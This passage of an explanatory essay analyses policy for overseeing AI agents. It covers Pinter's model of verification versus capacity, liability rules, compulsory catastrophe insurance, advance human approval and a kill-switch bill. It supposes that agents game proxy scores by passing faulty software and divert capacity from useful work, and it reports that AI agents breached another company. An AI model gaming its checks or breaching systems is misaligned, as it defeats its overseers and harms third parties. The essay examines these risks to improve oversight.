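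Owners can buy verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for faulty software. Verification of intensity s reduces the weight on the proxy score to ψ × e^(−s), and its cost rises with the square of s. Each owner chooses A and s to maximise the firm's value, taking wages and the common risk as given.

### Why more verification alone may not help

A firm that buys more verification expects its agent to do more useful work at the current wage. When every firm does the same, they all want more workers to complement the additional useful AI work. The number of workers is fixed, so wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, and agents divert some of the capacity that verification had returned to it.

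Workers gain what owners pay, so the higher wage is not itself a loss to society. But each owner based its spending on a larger response than it gets. Without a common risk, owners would buy too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off.

The common risk, by contrast, is a reason to buy more verification, because each owner ignores that its own verification makes a loss less likely for everyone else. Whether extra verification helps depends on which effect is larger.

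Pinter gives a numerical example in which each firm installs 1.196 units of capacity and the agent diverts 0.443 of them. Verification is 0.812, and the probability of a common loss that destroys half of output is about 4.3%. With these values, Pinter's formulas imply that the benefit of lower risk is about four times the harm from the wage effect, so extra verification would improve welfare. If each unit of diversion were less than roughly a quarter as dangerous, the wage effect would outweigh the benefit, and extra verification would make people slightly worse off.

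### Moving money from capacity to verification

The result is clearer if firms pay for verification by installing less AI. At the private optimum, an owner gets the same return from the last dollar spent on capacity as from the last dollar spent on verification. If the risk stays the same, moving a little money from capacity to verification therefore leaves the firm's useful capacity unchanged, because better control makes up for the smaller stock, and the only capacity lost is capacity that would have been diverted.

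In the numerical example, firms could cut capacity by about 0.45% and spend the savings on raising verification from 0.812 to 0.822. Diversion would fall by about 1.2%. The common loss would become slightly less likely, and useful work would rise slightly because firms could expect to keep more of their profit.

Making this change alone barely affects a firm's value, because the change is a small move away from the firm's own optimum and the reduction in risk goes mostly to others. Everyone benefits only if many firms make the change together. Pinter does not show that a subsidy for verification would produce this result, and firms might respond to one by changing their capacity in some other way.

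Pinter finds the same benefit in an economy with two industries, even where installing more AI in one of them would improve welfare. This makes the shift a safer recommendation than simply taxing AI, because a small charge on capacity improves welfare when applied to one industry but reduces it when applied to the other.

### What Pinter's result depends on

In the model, verification always weakens the agent's interest in the proxy score, and it never misses an error because a reviewer is tired or the agent has learned to hide its work. Verification also uses no labour. Firms pay for it out of resources set aside before production, so extra checking never takes workers away from other tasks. This assumption fits automatic tests better than human review, which is the more expensive part of oversight.

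The result also applies only to small changes from the point where firms have already chosen the combination of capacity and verification that is best for themselves. It requires the feedback from common risk to be weak enough that extra diversion dies out instead of growing. It does not show how large the shift should be.

Pinter models people as a single type of household that both owns the firms and earns the wages, so the model cannot show customers gaining at the expense of outsiders. The externality in the model is the risk that each firm adds to everyone's income. This fits a widespread failure of shared computer systems better than it fits harm to the applicants in the landlord example.

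Nobody has measured the main quantities. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values and collected 12 sets of answers. The answers implied that agents would divert 1–7% of capacity and that the annual probability of a common loss would be 0.1–1.3%. Two of the adverse scenarios the models supplied implied loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory, and it cannot replace data on what agents do.

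Still, proposals that only ask firms to spend more on oversight have a weakness, because the effect of that spending depends on how much AI the firms then deploy.

### Making developers liable

Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, which raises φ towards 100%. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms profit from unchecked deployment because others carry the risk, and they call for liability that covers extreme losses. In the landlord example, a developer that had to pay the full $25,000 would accept any fix that cost less.

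Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, make the fullest case for relying on liability instead of detailed rules. They were writing about a draft of the European Union's AI Act, which requires firms to manage risks before they put certain systems on the market. They argue that liability gives a firm reason to know what data its system uses and how to retrain it after something goes wrong. The firm could choose the cheapest way of avoiding harm, and a regulator would not have to predict every use of a general-purpose system.

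They would also divide liability according to the source of a problem. Data may become outdated because the world changes, or somebody may alter it deliberately to influence a system's outputs. Whichever company is better placed to deal with the problem, the developer or the deployer, should pay. The division matters because collecting new data and retraining can be worthwhile for society but too expensive for one firm acting in its own interest.

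New European product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, will test part of this idea. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the rules cover software and AI systems. People who claim compensation must show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses.

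The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers damage suffered by people, not companies, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. A separate directive on AI liability would have filled some of the gaps in these rules, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Other claims remain under national law, where it can be complicated to work out who is responsible for an AI system's failure.

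Harms that appear slowly are hard to bring to court under any rules. The new directive allows up to 25 years to bring claims for injuries that take a long time to appear, which is long enough for the diet in the earlier medical example to cause heart disease. But if 200 of every 10,000 people on the diet would have had a heart attack anyway, and the diet causes one more, each of the 201 victims could show only about a 0.5% chance that the diet was responsible. If courts require claimants to show that it probably was, no claimant wins and the developer pays nothing.

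Liability also deters less when a firm could cause more damage than it can pay for. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected cost is $10 million. A precaution that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would reduce expected harm by $50 million a year but the developer's expected cost by only $5 million, so the developer will not buy it.

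### Requiring insurance

Compulsory insurance could correct this, because the developer would pay for the risk every year instead of only after a disaster. If an insurer covered the whole $100 billion and set the premium at the expected loss, the developer would pay $100 million a year. The precaution would cut the premium to $50 million, so spending $30 million on it would make sense.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If the premium stays at $100 million either way, the developer saves nothing by being careful and loses even the $5 million incentive it had without insurance. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard. Insurers can limit it by inspecting firms, setting safety conditions, adjusting premiums and making the firm pay part of each claim.

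Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. In other cases they have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to treat compliance as a formality and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic non-product accidents, where managers tend to be overconfident and customers put little pressure on firms.

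The developer in the example would not choose this insurance, since it would pay $100 million to cover a risk that costs it only $10 million. Trout therefore recommends a law requiring only a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. The law would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would then stay inside the same company.

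Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. The largest practical problem is that insurers may be unable to price an event that has never happened. If the true annual risk were 1 in 100 and the insurer assumed 1 in 1,000, the premium and the reward for reducing the risk would both be a tenth of what they should be. Even with an accurate price, insurers may be unwilling to cover $100 billion. Liability insurance also pays only when somebody has a valid claim, so it does not help the heart attack victims who cannot prove theirs.

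### Requiring oversight in advance

A legal duty to check systems before or during use applies even without a victim, a lawsuit or a solvent defendant, so it is the natural way to deal with irreversible losses. According to Micallef Grimaud, the EU has moved from an early focus on liability towards rules that firms must follow in advance.

Kretschmer and colleagues object that human oversight is badly suited to rare harms. Reviewers can check only a sample of a large system's outputs. If a disastrous output occurs once in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 300,000 checks, which would cost $1.5 million at $5 each. People may also react too slowly to prevent the damage. Kretschmer and colleagues conclude that human oversight is useful only against problems that recur systematically, and only if somebody notices the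 pattern.

Their objection is strong against random sampling, but much weaker against requiring a person to approve specific actions in advance. Suppose an agent can make irreversible transfers, and a wrong one costs $10 million. If a $5 check catches 80% of errors, then under the checking rule from the earlier section, approval is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 1.6 million. A law could require approval for a short list of such actions and leave everything else to the firm. The approver's attention remains a problem, since someone who has seen 100,000 correct transfers may not read the next one.

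Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require AI companies to be able to shut down or restrict their models quickly. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* reports that two members of the US Congress cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the bill. In the delay formula, an immediate shutdown removes the repair time and cuts the harm in the original example from $85,000 to $50,000, but it does not prevent the events that occur before anyone raises the alarm. By Avcioglu's account, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the breach had ended, so a switch would have helped only if someone had noticed the activity while the breach was under way.

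Liability and required oversight fail in different situations, so there is good reason to use both. Liability suits moderate, traceable losses, which firms usually know more about preventing than regulators do. Requiring approval in advance makes sense for the few actions that could ruin someone or cause losses far beyond the developer's assets. If Pinter is right, a law that requires more checking will also work more reliably when firms free up resources for it by deploying somewhat less AI, since extra checking at an unchanged scale could bring little benefit or even a small loss.
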